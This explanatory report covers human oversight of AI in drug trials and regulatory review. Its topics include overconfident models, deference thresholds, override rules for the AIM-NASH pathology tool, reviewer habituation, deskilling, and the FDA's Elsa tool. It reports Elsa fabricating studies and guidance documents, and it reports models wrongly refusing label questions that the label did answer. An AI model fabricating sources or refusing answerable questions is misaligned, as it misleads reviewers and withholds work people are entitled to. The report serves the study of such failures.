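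Language models make this harder because their stated confidence tends to be too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of four answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. When the models treated the answers as their own, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the answers came from a user, it ranged from about 135% to 243%. A company therefore has to measure how often answers given with "95% confidence" are right, rather than assume that 95% of them are. Inflated scores can still help identify doubtful outputs if the less confident answers are wrong more often.

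Letting a model decide for itself when to hand over a case is also risky. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%. When the researchers gave it a threshold, it responded to the threshold but gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the proper weight. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) instead gives models the costs of acting and escalating and trains them with worked reasoning to choose between the two.

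A confidence threshold would also catch few omissions from the narratives, because a model scores only the sentences it writes.

### Research on AI that defers to people

A threshold is based only on how likely the model is to be wrong, but referring a case to a person helps only if that person is more likely to be right. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the field of learning to defer to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. In these systems, the software usually estimates how well the human expert would do on a case before assigning it to the expert or the model.

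Most systems that learn when to defer to an expert assume that the expert performs equally well all day, according to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). Its proposed method tracks the expert's workload and may leave a case with the AI when the expert is too tired to do better. A drug company can often take the simpler step of giving the case to someone else or waiting until the next morning. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists further risks, including overreliance on imperfect experts, error rates that differ between groups of patients, and unclear accountability for shared decisions.

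Setting aside a model's least confident outputs can reduce the failure rate among the rest. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports a 2026 test of models that outline tumours, using liver scans from a different source than their training data. One model failed completely on 28.8% of the scans, often by marking no tumour at all. When the researchers removed the 30% of cases in which it was least confident, it failed on 7.2% of the rest. It had no complete failures among the half in which it was most confident.

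Much of this gain needed no confidence score. For about the first fifth of cases removed, a rule that removed scans where the model marked no tumour worked just as well. The deferred cases were also mostly small tumours, so a person who took them over would get the hardest scans, and the test did not measure how well people would do on them. Another model marked a tumour in every scan, but its outlines were poor even in the half of cases where it was most confident.

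### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out some of the reviewer's options. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation using it to carry out.

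Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

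For certain biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

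Most AI used to develop medicines will fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). The rules mainly cover a list of stand-alone uses, in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices. Drafting a patient narrative is not a listed use, and the law on medicines is not one of the listed product laws. Some software in a trial could still qualify as a medical device, so a sponsor should check each use.

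The invented company can still use Article 14 as a checklist. But the article, like the Commission's definition of a human in the loop, concerns only what people are able to do, and a tool could have an override button that nobody has the time or standing to press. Chiodo and colleagues also criticise the article for oversimplifying human involvement, which can range from only being able to stop a system to having repeated exchanges with it.

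### The right to reject a reading: AIM-NASH

AIM-NASH is a detailed example of how regulators define the power to set an AI output aside. The tool, made by the US company PathAI, scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a severe fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. It scores fat and inflammation each from 0 to 3, ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2, and fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4. Sponsors use the scores to decide who can enter a trial and whether the drug worked.

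EMA's human medicines committee adopted its opinion qualifying AIM-NASH in February 2025. FDA (2025) followed on 8 December, and AIM-NASH was the first AI drug development tool it had qualified. Sponsors can now use the tool for its stated purpose without proving its value again in each application. Several experts normally read each biopsy independently in NASH trials, but PathAI (2025) says one pathologist can do the work with its tool.

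That pathologist first confirms that the sample is good enough to score and looks for other findings, then accepts or rejects each of the four scores. The FDA says pathologists remain fully responsible for the final interpretation.

In practice, a pathologist's right to reject an AI tool's score is limited. Under EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), a pathologist accepts the tool's score if their own is within one point of it. If the scores differ by two points, the pathologist rejects the tool's score and a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is final. According to PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*, readers may likewise change a score if they disagree by more than one point. They can also reject a poor sample, or ask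 the laboratory to cut, stain or scan it again.

The rule is meant to limit individual bias and inconsistency, which are well-known problems in reading these biopsies. But a one-point difference can decide whether a patient counts as a success, because a common goal in these trials is to improve fibrosis by at least one stage. Suppose a patient starts at stage 3, and after treatment the tool scores the biopsy as stage 2 while the pathologist still sees stage 3. The patient may count as improved because of a score that the responsible pathologist believes is wrong.

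The main validation study used 1,501 biopsy cases from three completed trials. Two expert pathologists set the reference score for each case, and a third broke ties. Eight other pathologists scored the cases by hand, with at least three scoring each case, and six scored them with AIM-NASH, with one scoring each case. The table gives each method's agreement with the reference as a weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

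| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

Pathologists with the tool did better than pathologists alone on inflammation and ballooning. On fat and fibrosis, they met the study's goal of a kappa no more than 0.1 worse. However, their review added at most 0.017 to the tool's own kappa, probably in part because the workflow left them little to change. They differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%. Kappa also doesn't measure whether pathologists notice a spoiled slide or signs of another disease, which may be the more valuable part of the review.

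The tool was weakest on mild scarring. Assisted readers agreed with the reference panel on 34.7% of the 170 biopsies the panel put at fibrosis stage 1, compared with 60.0% for pathologists alone. Assisted readers misread 111 of these biopsies, 96 of them by a single stage, and the workflow does not let a pathologist correct one-stage errors. They read 62 as stage 2, which could admit a patient to a trial meant for people with more advanced scarring. At stage 3, assisted readers agreed with the panel on 79.4% of cases, compared with 66.7% for pathologists alone.

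### Overriding the wrong outputs

The strict limits on AIM-NASH make more sense given that people can misuse the power to override, for example by rejecting correct outputs. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports that when readers in Singapore disagreed with an AI, the AI was right in 55% of disagreements with consultants, 63% with senior residents and 67% with junior residents. Readers who always overrode it would have been wrong more often than right, but those who always deferred to it would have given up a correct answer in 33% to 45% of disagreements. A reader who disagrees should therefore look again before overriding.

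The other misuse is to reject only unwelcome outputs, which can bias a trial even if every correction is right. Suppose 100 patients take an ineffective drug and 100 take a placebo. In each group, 30 patients truly improve and an AI reports 30 improvements, but ten of those it reports are false and it misses ten real ones. A reviewer who hopes the drug works rechecks only the treated patients whom the AI called "not improved", and corrects the ten it missed. The trial now reports 40 improvements on the drug and 30 on the placebo.

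If she rechecked every "not improved" reading without knowing who had taken the drug, both groups would rise to 40. The false difference would disappear, but both improvement rates would still be too high. To correct the rates, she would also have to recheck the "improved" readings.

A sponsor that sees two sets of readings before choosing one could bias a trial's result. PathAI applied AIM-NASH, without a pathologist, to the completed FALCON 1 trial of the drug pegbelfermin. The tool's scores showed a statistically significant effect on the main measure, but the original pathologist's did not. In a trial of semaglutide, the tool's scores made the lower doses look less effective. EMA took the changes in both directions as reassurance that the tool does not introduce systematic bias, but a sponsor could still choose whichever scores favored its drug.

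EMA also saw a risk in the rejected slides, because two people would score them, while the tool largely determined the scores for the rest. It said rejections had been negligible so far, but advised sponsors to plan an analysis of whether the drug's measured effect for those slides differs between the AI scores and the human scores.

### Rules fixed before the results are known

A sponsor can prevent most selective overriding by writing the rules before anyone knows which outputs will be welcome. For the narratives, the company could approve these before the model produces its first draft:

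- Every narrative reports all dose changes and all other medicines in the 30 days before the event.
- The same triggers and checks apply to every participant, whether on the drug or the placebo.
- A named physician outside the drug's development team settles disputes within two working days, without knowing the participant's treatment group where that is possible.
- The system keeps the original draft, and the decision record gives the reason for any change.
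- At the end, a statistician compares how often reviewers changed or set aside drafts in each treatment group.

Suppose the writer has added the dose increase of 3 March to the narrative for participant 0417, who went into hospital with liver injury nine days later. Before the safety physician signs, the head of the development team asks the writer to restore the AI's wording, saying that the increase was routine and that mentioning it implies the drug was to blame.

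The first rule requires the writer to include the increase because it is in the dosing record and falls within the 30 days, so she doesn't have to argue about blame. The rule is also fair to the drug, because she must report that the participant had been taking another medicine that can harm the liver. If the head of development believes the dosing record is wrong, she can ask the hospital for evidence and hold the narrative until it replies.

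If he still objects, she escalates the case to the named physician, who sees the draft, the records and both arguments. The physician can change how the narrative describes the increase, for instance by adding that the trial protocol called for it, but can't leave the increase out without breaking a rule the company approved before anyone knew about this patient. She should also ask the tool's owner whether other drafts have left out dose changes, and the owner should suspend the tool if they have.

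## Watching reliance over time and keeping people able to work without AI

A company decides how much its people may rely on a tool when it approves the rules for using it, but their reliance can grow afterward. Suppose the invented company is pleased with its narratives and uses the tool again for its next trials. A year later, its writers may depend on the drafts much more than the register allows, even though nobody proposed a change.

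### How reliance grows without a decision

A run of good drafts is probably the most common reason people check less carefully. A writer who has compared 200 drafts with the dosing records and found three missing dose changes will be tempted to only glance at the next record. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) describes a similar pattern among people who review code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, they approved more of the code and wrote 28% fewer comments on it. The researchers think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had come to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. But it can be sensible to spend less time inspecting work that is usually good, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out this explanation.

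Experienced users also let AI do more without their approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic on its coding tool, Claude Code. New users let the tool carry out every action without their approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. People who distrusted the tool may have stopped using it early, so the figures do not show how much any one person changed.

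Reliance can also grow even when nobody's habits change. If the only writer who knows that the tool handles infusions badly leaves the company, her replacement will follow the same procedure without knowing to be suspicious of its work on infusions. A supplier may add a button that suggests whether the drug caused the event, and a physician in a hurry may press it. The supplier may also update the model, making the company's earlier test results out of date.

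### What to monitor

Five signals can help the company notice these changes, but each has blind spots.

| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts changed or rejected | That the drafts, the cases or the reviewers have changed | Which of them changed |
| Review time per narrative | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the text | Whether a long review was careful |
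| Planted errors found | The share of such errors that reviewers catch | How reviewers do on kinds of error nobody planted |
| Errors discovered later | Real errors that got past every check | Errors nobody has discovered, and how well the checks work now |
| Use outside the approved context | Tasks for which nobody has tested the tool | Whether anyone relied on the output |

To measure review time, the company should record how long a writer actively works in the draft and the patient's records, rather than the total time between the draft's arrival and its approval. In the code study, reviewers took longer to reach a decision even as they commented less. The researchers' best explanation is that the code waited longer in a queue and then got a shorter review. A manager who saw only the total time might have concluded that the reviewers were becoming more careful.

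Errors discovered later are the most convincing evidence of a problem, because nobody can dismiss them as artificial. But the regulator may not ask about a missing dose increase until eight months after the company submits the report. The number of errors found also depends on how hard people look, so it may rise only because someone has started an audit.

The company can find use outside the approved context by comparing the tool's logs with the register. A program can also search signed narratives for phrases such as "related to the study drug", since the tool is not supposed to assess causation. The physician may have added the phrase as their own judgement, so someone has to check whether it was in the stored draft.

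Staff turnover can distort any signal that depends on reviewers' judgement. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem in a programme where people scored batches of an AI agent's interviews. The average scores diverged from the scores adjusted for each reviewer's standards exactly when the group of reviewers changed. To separate differences between reviewers from changes in the agent, the researchers compared reviewers on interviews from the same batch, where the agent could not have changed.

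The company can do the same by giving two writers the same 50 drafts. If one corrects 12 and the other corrects four, the share of corrected drafts will fall when work moves from the stricter writer to the more lenient one. Tracking one writer over time avoids this problem, but she may become less careful.

### When corrections fall from 12% to 2%

Suppose the writers corrected factual errors in 240 of the 2,000 narratives (12%) for the first trial, and in 40 of another 2,000 (2%) a year later. The model may have improved, as the head of medical writing would like to report, or the writers may have stopped looking for errors. Shorter review times would fit either explanation. Errors discovered later might show which is right, but perhaps after the regulator has made its decision.

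Of the five signals, only planted errors can show in time to act whether the model has improved or the writers have become less careful, and only if the company planted them at both dates. Suppose the writers found 60 of 100 planted errors during the first trial. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 240 narratives they corrected were 60% of the faulty ones, so about 400 drafts were faulty and about 160 went uncorrected. The table shows what three possible results from the second trial would mean.

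| Planted errors found in the second trial | Estimated faulty drafts | Corrected | Left uncorrected | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 67 | 40 | 27 | The drafts are better and the writers are as careful as before |
| 30 of 100 | 133 | 40 | 93 | The drafts are better but the writers are less careful |
| 10 of 100 | 400 | 40 | 360 | The drafts are no better and the writers are much less careful |

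If the company had planted errors only in the second trial and the writers had found 30, it could still estimate that 93 faulty narratives remained. But it would not know whether the writers had become less careful, because they might always have caught only 30%.

These estimates are rough. If the writers find 10 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 6% to 17%, so the number of faulty drafts could be anywhere from about 230 to 730. A test of this size can distinguish a 10% detection rate from a 60% rate, but not a 50% rate from a 60% rate.

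The errors also have to be equally hard to find in both tests. If the second set contains more wrong dates and fewer omissions, which are harder to find, the writers will seem to have improved. A new model may make new kinds of mistakes, so the company should repeat the original kinds for comparison, add some of the new kinds, and report the two rates separately.

Planted errors cannot show why the drafts improved. The second trial may have tested a drug with one fixed daily dose, which gave the model few dose changes to omit. To check whether the new version is better, the company can run it on data from the first trial and compare the results with the original drafts, which it stored unedited.

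If the writers found only 10 planted errors, the company should have other people recheck the second trial's narratives against the patients' records. It should also find out whether the writers had enough time. If they found 60, the company has some reason to consider lighter checks, but it should first grade the lighter arrangement as a new use.

### What should reopen an approved level of reliance

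The FDA draft guidance has a section on "life cycle maintenance", which is planned work to keep a model suitable for its context of use as the model changes, intentionally or not. Companies usually assess a model on fixed data at one point in time, but this section covers models that stay in use for longer. Its main example is manufacturing, although the FDA notes that models used after a drug's approval may need the same care.

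The FDA wants manufacturers to monitor such models continually. A manufacturer should specify in its plan how and how often it will measure performance, and what will trigger a new test. It keeps the plan in its quality system and summarises it in the marketing application if the model is specific to a product or process. After a change, the manufacturer may have to repeat part of the original assessment, which can include retraining and retesting the model. It must report changes that affect the model's performance where the regulations require it. In its application, it can propose which later changes it may make without first submitting them to the FDA.

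A software update to the Drug B camera system would call for a new assessment. A switch to tinted glass could too, because even with the same model, the images would no longer resemble those the manufacturer used to test it.

The section may not cover the narratives, for the same reasons as the rest of the guidance, but the company can still use its approach. When the supplier changes the model, the company can run the new version on a fixed set of cases with known answers. It should then repeat the planted-error test, which covers the writers as well as the model. A trial in children with weight-based doses would produce a new kind of data and would need its own comparison of drafts with records. An incident, such as a regulator finding a missing dose increase, should reopen the approval even if the tool and the data have not changed.

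Writers can gradually start to skim without any of these events occurring, which is the main reason to schedule a review as well. The company's register sets that review for 1 March 2027 at the latest. The FDA section covers changes in the model, its inputs and the manufacturing process, but does not mention changes in the people who check the output. If half the writers have joined since the last planted-error test, its result does not cover them, so the company should make staff turnover a trigger for review.

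The FDA says a company that finds a model's credibility insufficient can add other evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or narrow the context of use. For the narratives, the company could add a program that lists every dose change, or restrict the model to producing timelines.

### Whether people lose skills by using AI

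Setting aside an AI tool helps only if people can still do the work without it. Deskilling means losing the ability to do or judge a task unaided because AI usually does it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 that the same 19 doctors later performed with it off. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to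 10.5).

The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. The two groups of patients differed in age, sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that other differences probably remained and that the paper does not explain clearly how the researchers selected patients. Zhou also objects that the paper does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, so busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection.

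Another result makes lost skill a less convincing explanation. After the AI arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But a change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. If AI was the cause, they more likely paid less attention without it, and the researchers also suggest a loss of motivation and focus.

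A prospective trial in Norway found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
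|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning during the trial could have hidden a loss.

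Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline might therefore disappear once people work without AI for a while. However, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms and found no decline in the rooms without it. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, matching patients examined with AI to patients examined without it, but ordinary improvement over that time could have masked some loss of skill. The colonoscopy studies show that deskilling is possible, but not that it is usual or lasting.

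Randomised experiments have found that people do worse immediately after losing access to AI, though on much simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which online participants solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. In the first, those who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. But this comparison excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed more weak solvers from the group without AI. The second experiment, with 585 people, corrected for this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

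In the second experiment, the people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not have caused this difference. The session lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short to show that anyone lost a skill they already had. The results may instead show that people make less effort when they have just become used to help.

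The quality of AI-assisted work is also a poor guide to what someone can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, but their performance with AI still overstated how well they did without it. A company can't tell from a writer's AI-assisted narratives whether she could write one herself.

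### Skills people never acquire

A medical writer who wrote narratives for ten years before AI was introduced may become slow or careless without practice, but she still knows what a good narrative requires. Someone who joined afterwards may never have learned. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that ultrasound trainees who learn only with AI may never learn to recognise its mistakes. Monitoring for a decline in skill would miss this problem in a new writer, because she has no earlier performance for comparison.

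*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI interferes with learning at work. Fifty-two software developers completed two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the group with the assistant scored 17% lower. That group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent so long writing questions to the assistant.

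How developers used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Those who asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions averaged 65% to 86%, depending on their approach, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged 24% to 39%. These groups were small. The developers also chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have both asked better questions and learned more.

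AI can also help people learn. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after using it. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees learned to stitch kidney wounds with a surgical robot while an AI showed them the path an expert would take. When they worked without the guidance, they still outperformed the comparison group on six measures. These trainees had to make the movements themselves, whereas a writer who gets a finished narrative from an AI has little left to practise.

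### Keeping people able to work without the tool

The Decoder reported that experts commenting on the Polish study called for regular practice without AI. This is sensible but may not be enough, because the Polish doctors were already performing almost half their colonoscopies without AI when their unaided detection rate fell. If the rate fell because they had become less attentive, more practice would help only if someone also measured the results.

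The company could have its writers prepare 5% of the narratives, or 100 of 2,000, from the records without seeing the AI drafts. Writing a narrative takes two hours and carefully checking a draft takes 45 minutes, so this would add 125 hours. In return, the company could compare the writers' narratives with the AI drafts to look for omissions, and would learn how often its own writers leave out dose changes.

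New writers should write twenty narratives from the records before they get access to AI, which would take about 40 hours. Completing a fixed number does not guarantee that someone has learned, so the company should also require each new writer to find a set share of planted omissions before she checks drafts alone. The experiment with developers supports training people first only indirectly, since it did not test whether training before access to AI protects people afterwards.

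Rotation means moving people between checking drafts and working directly from the records. It could interrupt the long runs of good drafts that encourage skimming, though none of these studies tested it. A writer who moves to another drug every month will know less about each one, so the company could instead rotate tasks within one trial, with the writer checking drafts for three weeks and writing from the records in the fourth.

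The company should also rehearse working without the tool. It could switch the tool off without warning for 20 narratives and record how long they take and how many errors an independent checker finds. The company had earlier assumed that ten writers could finish 500 narratives by hand in two and a half weeks, at two hours each. If narratives take three hours each in the rehearsal, the writers would need almost four weeks. A rehearsal may also reveal simpler problems, such as a missing template or a writer who no longer has access to the trial database.

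### Which skills can lapse

People have always let some skills go when a reliable tool replaced them, and trying to preserve them all would waste much of what AI saves. Jason Dominitz, who led a study of AI in US veterans' hospitals, compares dependence on AI to drivers' dependence on blind-spot indicators and reversing cameras. Drivers may have more accidents when the devices are missing, but the devices may prevent more accidents than their absence causes. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that in his study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at the others. The study did not measure how well doctors who had used the AI performed without it.

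A company could buy a backup tool to cover outages, but reviewers would still need the skill to recognize when a working tool's output is wrong. A skill can reasonably lapse if reviewers can judge the output without it and the company can manage without it during an outage. Two examples are formatting a narrative in the house style and converting grams to milligrams by hand, which ordinary software does better.

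A reviewer needs to be able to read a dosing record, recognise which facts bear on causation, and notice when a sequence of events makes no medical sense. She also needs to know what the rules require, which the owner of Purolea did not know. Similarly, in programming, Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact command syntax to matter less as AI improves, but they consider reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts necessary for supervising it.

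Writing a narrative is harder to classify. The company may no longer need people to write narratives, but people learn which facts matter and where the data are ambiguous by writing them from the records. Until the company can teach this another way, everyone who checks drafts should still write a few narratives from the records in each trial, even if they have become slower at it.

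## How medicines regulators rely on AI in their own reviews

The company's 2,000 narratives go to a regulator's reviewer, who may also use AI to read them. Her reliance on AI differs from the company's because she is the last independent check before patients take the drug. If a medical writer misses a dose increase, the company's physician or the reviewer may catch it, but if neither does, the problem may next appear as liver injuries in patients.

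A reviewer's errors also affect many more people. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 2,000. A trial that gives it to 4,000 people would produce about two cases, so the reviewer would have only two case narratives to judge from. If the reviewer misses the risk and two million people later take the drug, about 1,000 of them will suffer liver failure. The error can also spread abroad, because smaller regulators may rely on the FDA's or EMA's assessment. Rejecting a good drug because an AI tool reported a side effect that never occurred would also harm patients who needed it.

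### Elsa, the FDA's internal tool

The FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot for its staff, on 2 June 2025. It grew out of an earlier program in the agency's drug centre, according to BioPharma Dive. In its launch announcement, the FDA said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial protocols and choose which sites to inspect. Elsa could also summarise side-effect reports and compare drug labels.

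From the start, some FDA staff found Elsa accurate and helpful while others got wrong answers, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*. In July, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One said that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). An FDA reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* said Elsa had made up FDA guidance documents so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for them. The reviewer stopped using Elsa to draft letters to companies when those letters cite guidance.

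These accounts come from a few anonymous employees, concern an early version of Elsa and give no error rate. They also include only errors that the employees caught. An invented document is fairly easy to catch because nobody can find it, but if Elsa had left out a real study, the employees would have had no reference to check.

The agency's replies were inconsistent. In June, Jeremy Walsh, then the chief AI officer, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" because it has to give citations when staff work on documents. He later clarified that this applied only when staff used document libraries, and that otherwise Elsa could make things up, as any language model can, according to RAPS's *FDA* (2025). Marty Makary, then the commissioner, told CNN he had not heard the employees' specific concerns. The health department, which oversees the FDA, said CNN had taken information out of context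 and used sources who had never tried the current version of Elsa. But its spokesperson told NOTUS that language models inherently hallucinate, and that the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training for this reason.

Even Walsh's corrected claim was too strong, because a tool that has to cite a document can still misread it, as the models tested by Young, Fonseca and Poston did.

*FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) reports that on 1 December 2025 the FDA gave all its staff access to AI agents, which can plan and carry out a task in several steps. The FDA said their use was optional and listed reviews of products before approval and "review validation" among the possible tasks. It did not explain what "review validation" means. If an agent checks a reviewer's assessment, and the reviewer based that assessment on an AI summary, the agent may miss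 the same facts the summary missed.

The FDA released Elsa 4.0 on 6 May 2026, together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data. Elsa can now generate documents, analyse data and draw charts, and staff can build their own agents in it. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA had also replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a manufacturer that made a similar change could have to repeat some of its tests. The agency does not appear to have published a comparison of Elsa before and after the change.

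### What changes when the tool finds the documents

In 2025 Elsa could not open agency files by itself, so reviewers had to supply the documents. This made it less useful, but reviewers knew exactly which documents it had been given. If a reviewer uploaded 12 study reports and the summary mentioned no liver findings, she could search those 12 reports for any findings it had missed.

With HALO, Elsa "sits on top of our data", as Walsh put it in the FDA's announcement. The reviewer can ask a question without uploading anything, and the software chooses which documents to retrieve. If the answer mentions no liver findings, the model may have left them out, or the search may have missed the report that contains them. The reviewer can check for omissions by reading the cited documents, but the citations won't list a report the search missed. If the search retrieves 90% of the important findings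 and the summary keeps 90% of those, the reviewer will see only 81% of the important findings.

Searching even a single document can be hard for language models. FDA staff helped write *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test with more than 17,000 questions about 700 drug labels. Ten models answered 78% to 82% of questions about a single section correctly when given only the passages that contained the answer. When the models had to find the passage in the whole label, the best score was 56%. On questions that combined two sections, the best score was 82% with only the relevant passages and 47% with the whole label.

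The leading models correctly declined to answer almost all the questions that the label didn't answer, but they also declined many that it did. Their scores imply that at least two-fifths of their refusals were mistakes. If such a model declines a reviewer's question about liver monitoring, the refusal is therefore weak evidence that the label doesn't cover it.

These results do not measure Elsa's accuracy. None of the ten models was a version of Gemini, and the best of them are well behind the leading models of December 2026. A language model wrote the questions, usually from one or two passages of a label, so some may be ambiguous to a model given the whole label. But the FDA could run the same test on Elsa and publish the scores.

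A shared platform can also pass errors from one review to the next, as Athni warns. Suppose a reviewer saves an AI summary that omits a liver finding. If a colleague's search a year later retrieves the summary instead of the original report, the omission will look like the agency's conclusion. The FDA could reduce this risk by labelling AI-drafted documents and ranking the sponsor's original submissions higher in search results.

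AI also makes confidentiality harder to protect. Turow (2026) explains in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, an account of a food and drug law conference, that FDA staff are not allowed to use one sponsor's application to inform their review of another's. The FDA says its models do not train on companies' data, but a search could still retrieve the wrong company's file. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* reports that, according to officials, HALO separates data by centre. That alone would not separate the files of two rival cancer drugs under review in the same centre. The system would also need to limit each search to the files the reviewer may use, and keep a log of what it retrieved.

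### What the FDA gains

The case for using AI in reviews is strong. Turow reports that, according to FDA officials, staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, past decisions and submissions. If AI reduces that work, reviewers can spend more time judging the evidence, and patients may get an effective drug sooner. Robert Califf, who has twice led the FDA, told NOTUS that reviewers could use the time to work directly with companies and to look for fabricated data.

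AI may also find things that people would miss. Elsa 4.0 can turn scanned documents into searchable text, so a reviewer might find a relevant animal study in a file unopened for decades. Walsh said in 2025 that the fastest studies from Sentinel, the FDA's safety monitoring system, took three to four weeks, and that AI could potentially produce them in real time. Another official described using AI to look for patterns before and after inspections, including signs of fraud in a pilot project on shrimp.

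A large application can run to far more pages than one person can study closely. A reviewer without AI therefore also has to choose what to read, and may choose badly, so it would be unfair to compare AI tools with a reviewer who reads everything.

However, the published results measure speed better than quality. Since April 2026, for example, the FDA has used AI to choose low-risk sites for one-day inspections. Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* reports that the agency had completed more than 40 by May, and that most required no further action. The sites may have been low-risk, or the inspectors may have had too little time to find problems. The FDA could find out by fully inspecting a random sample of the sites that the AI rated low-risk.

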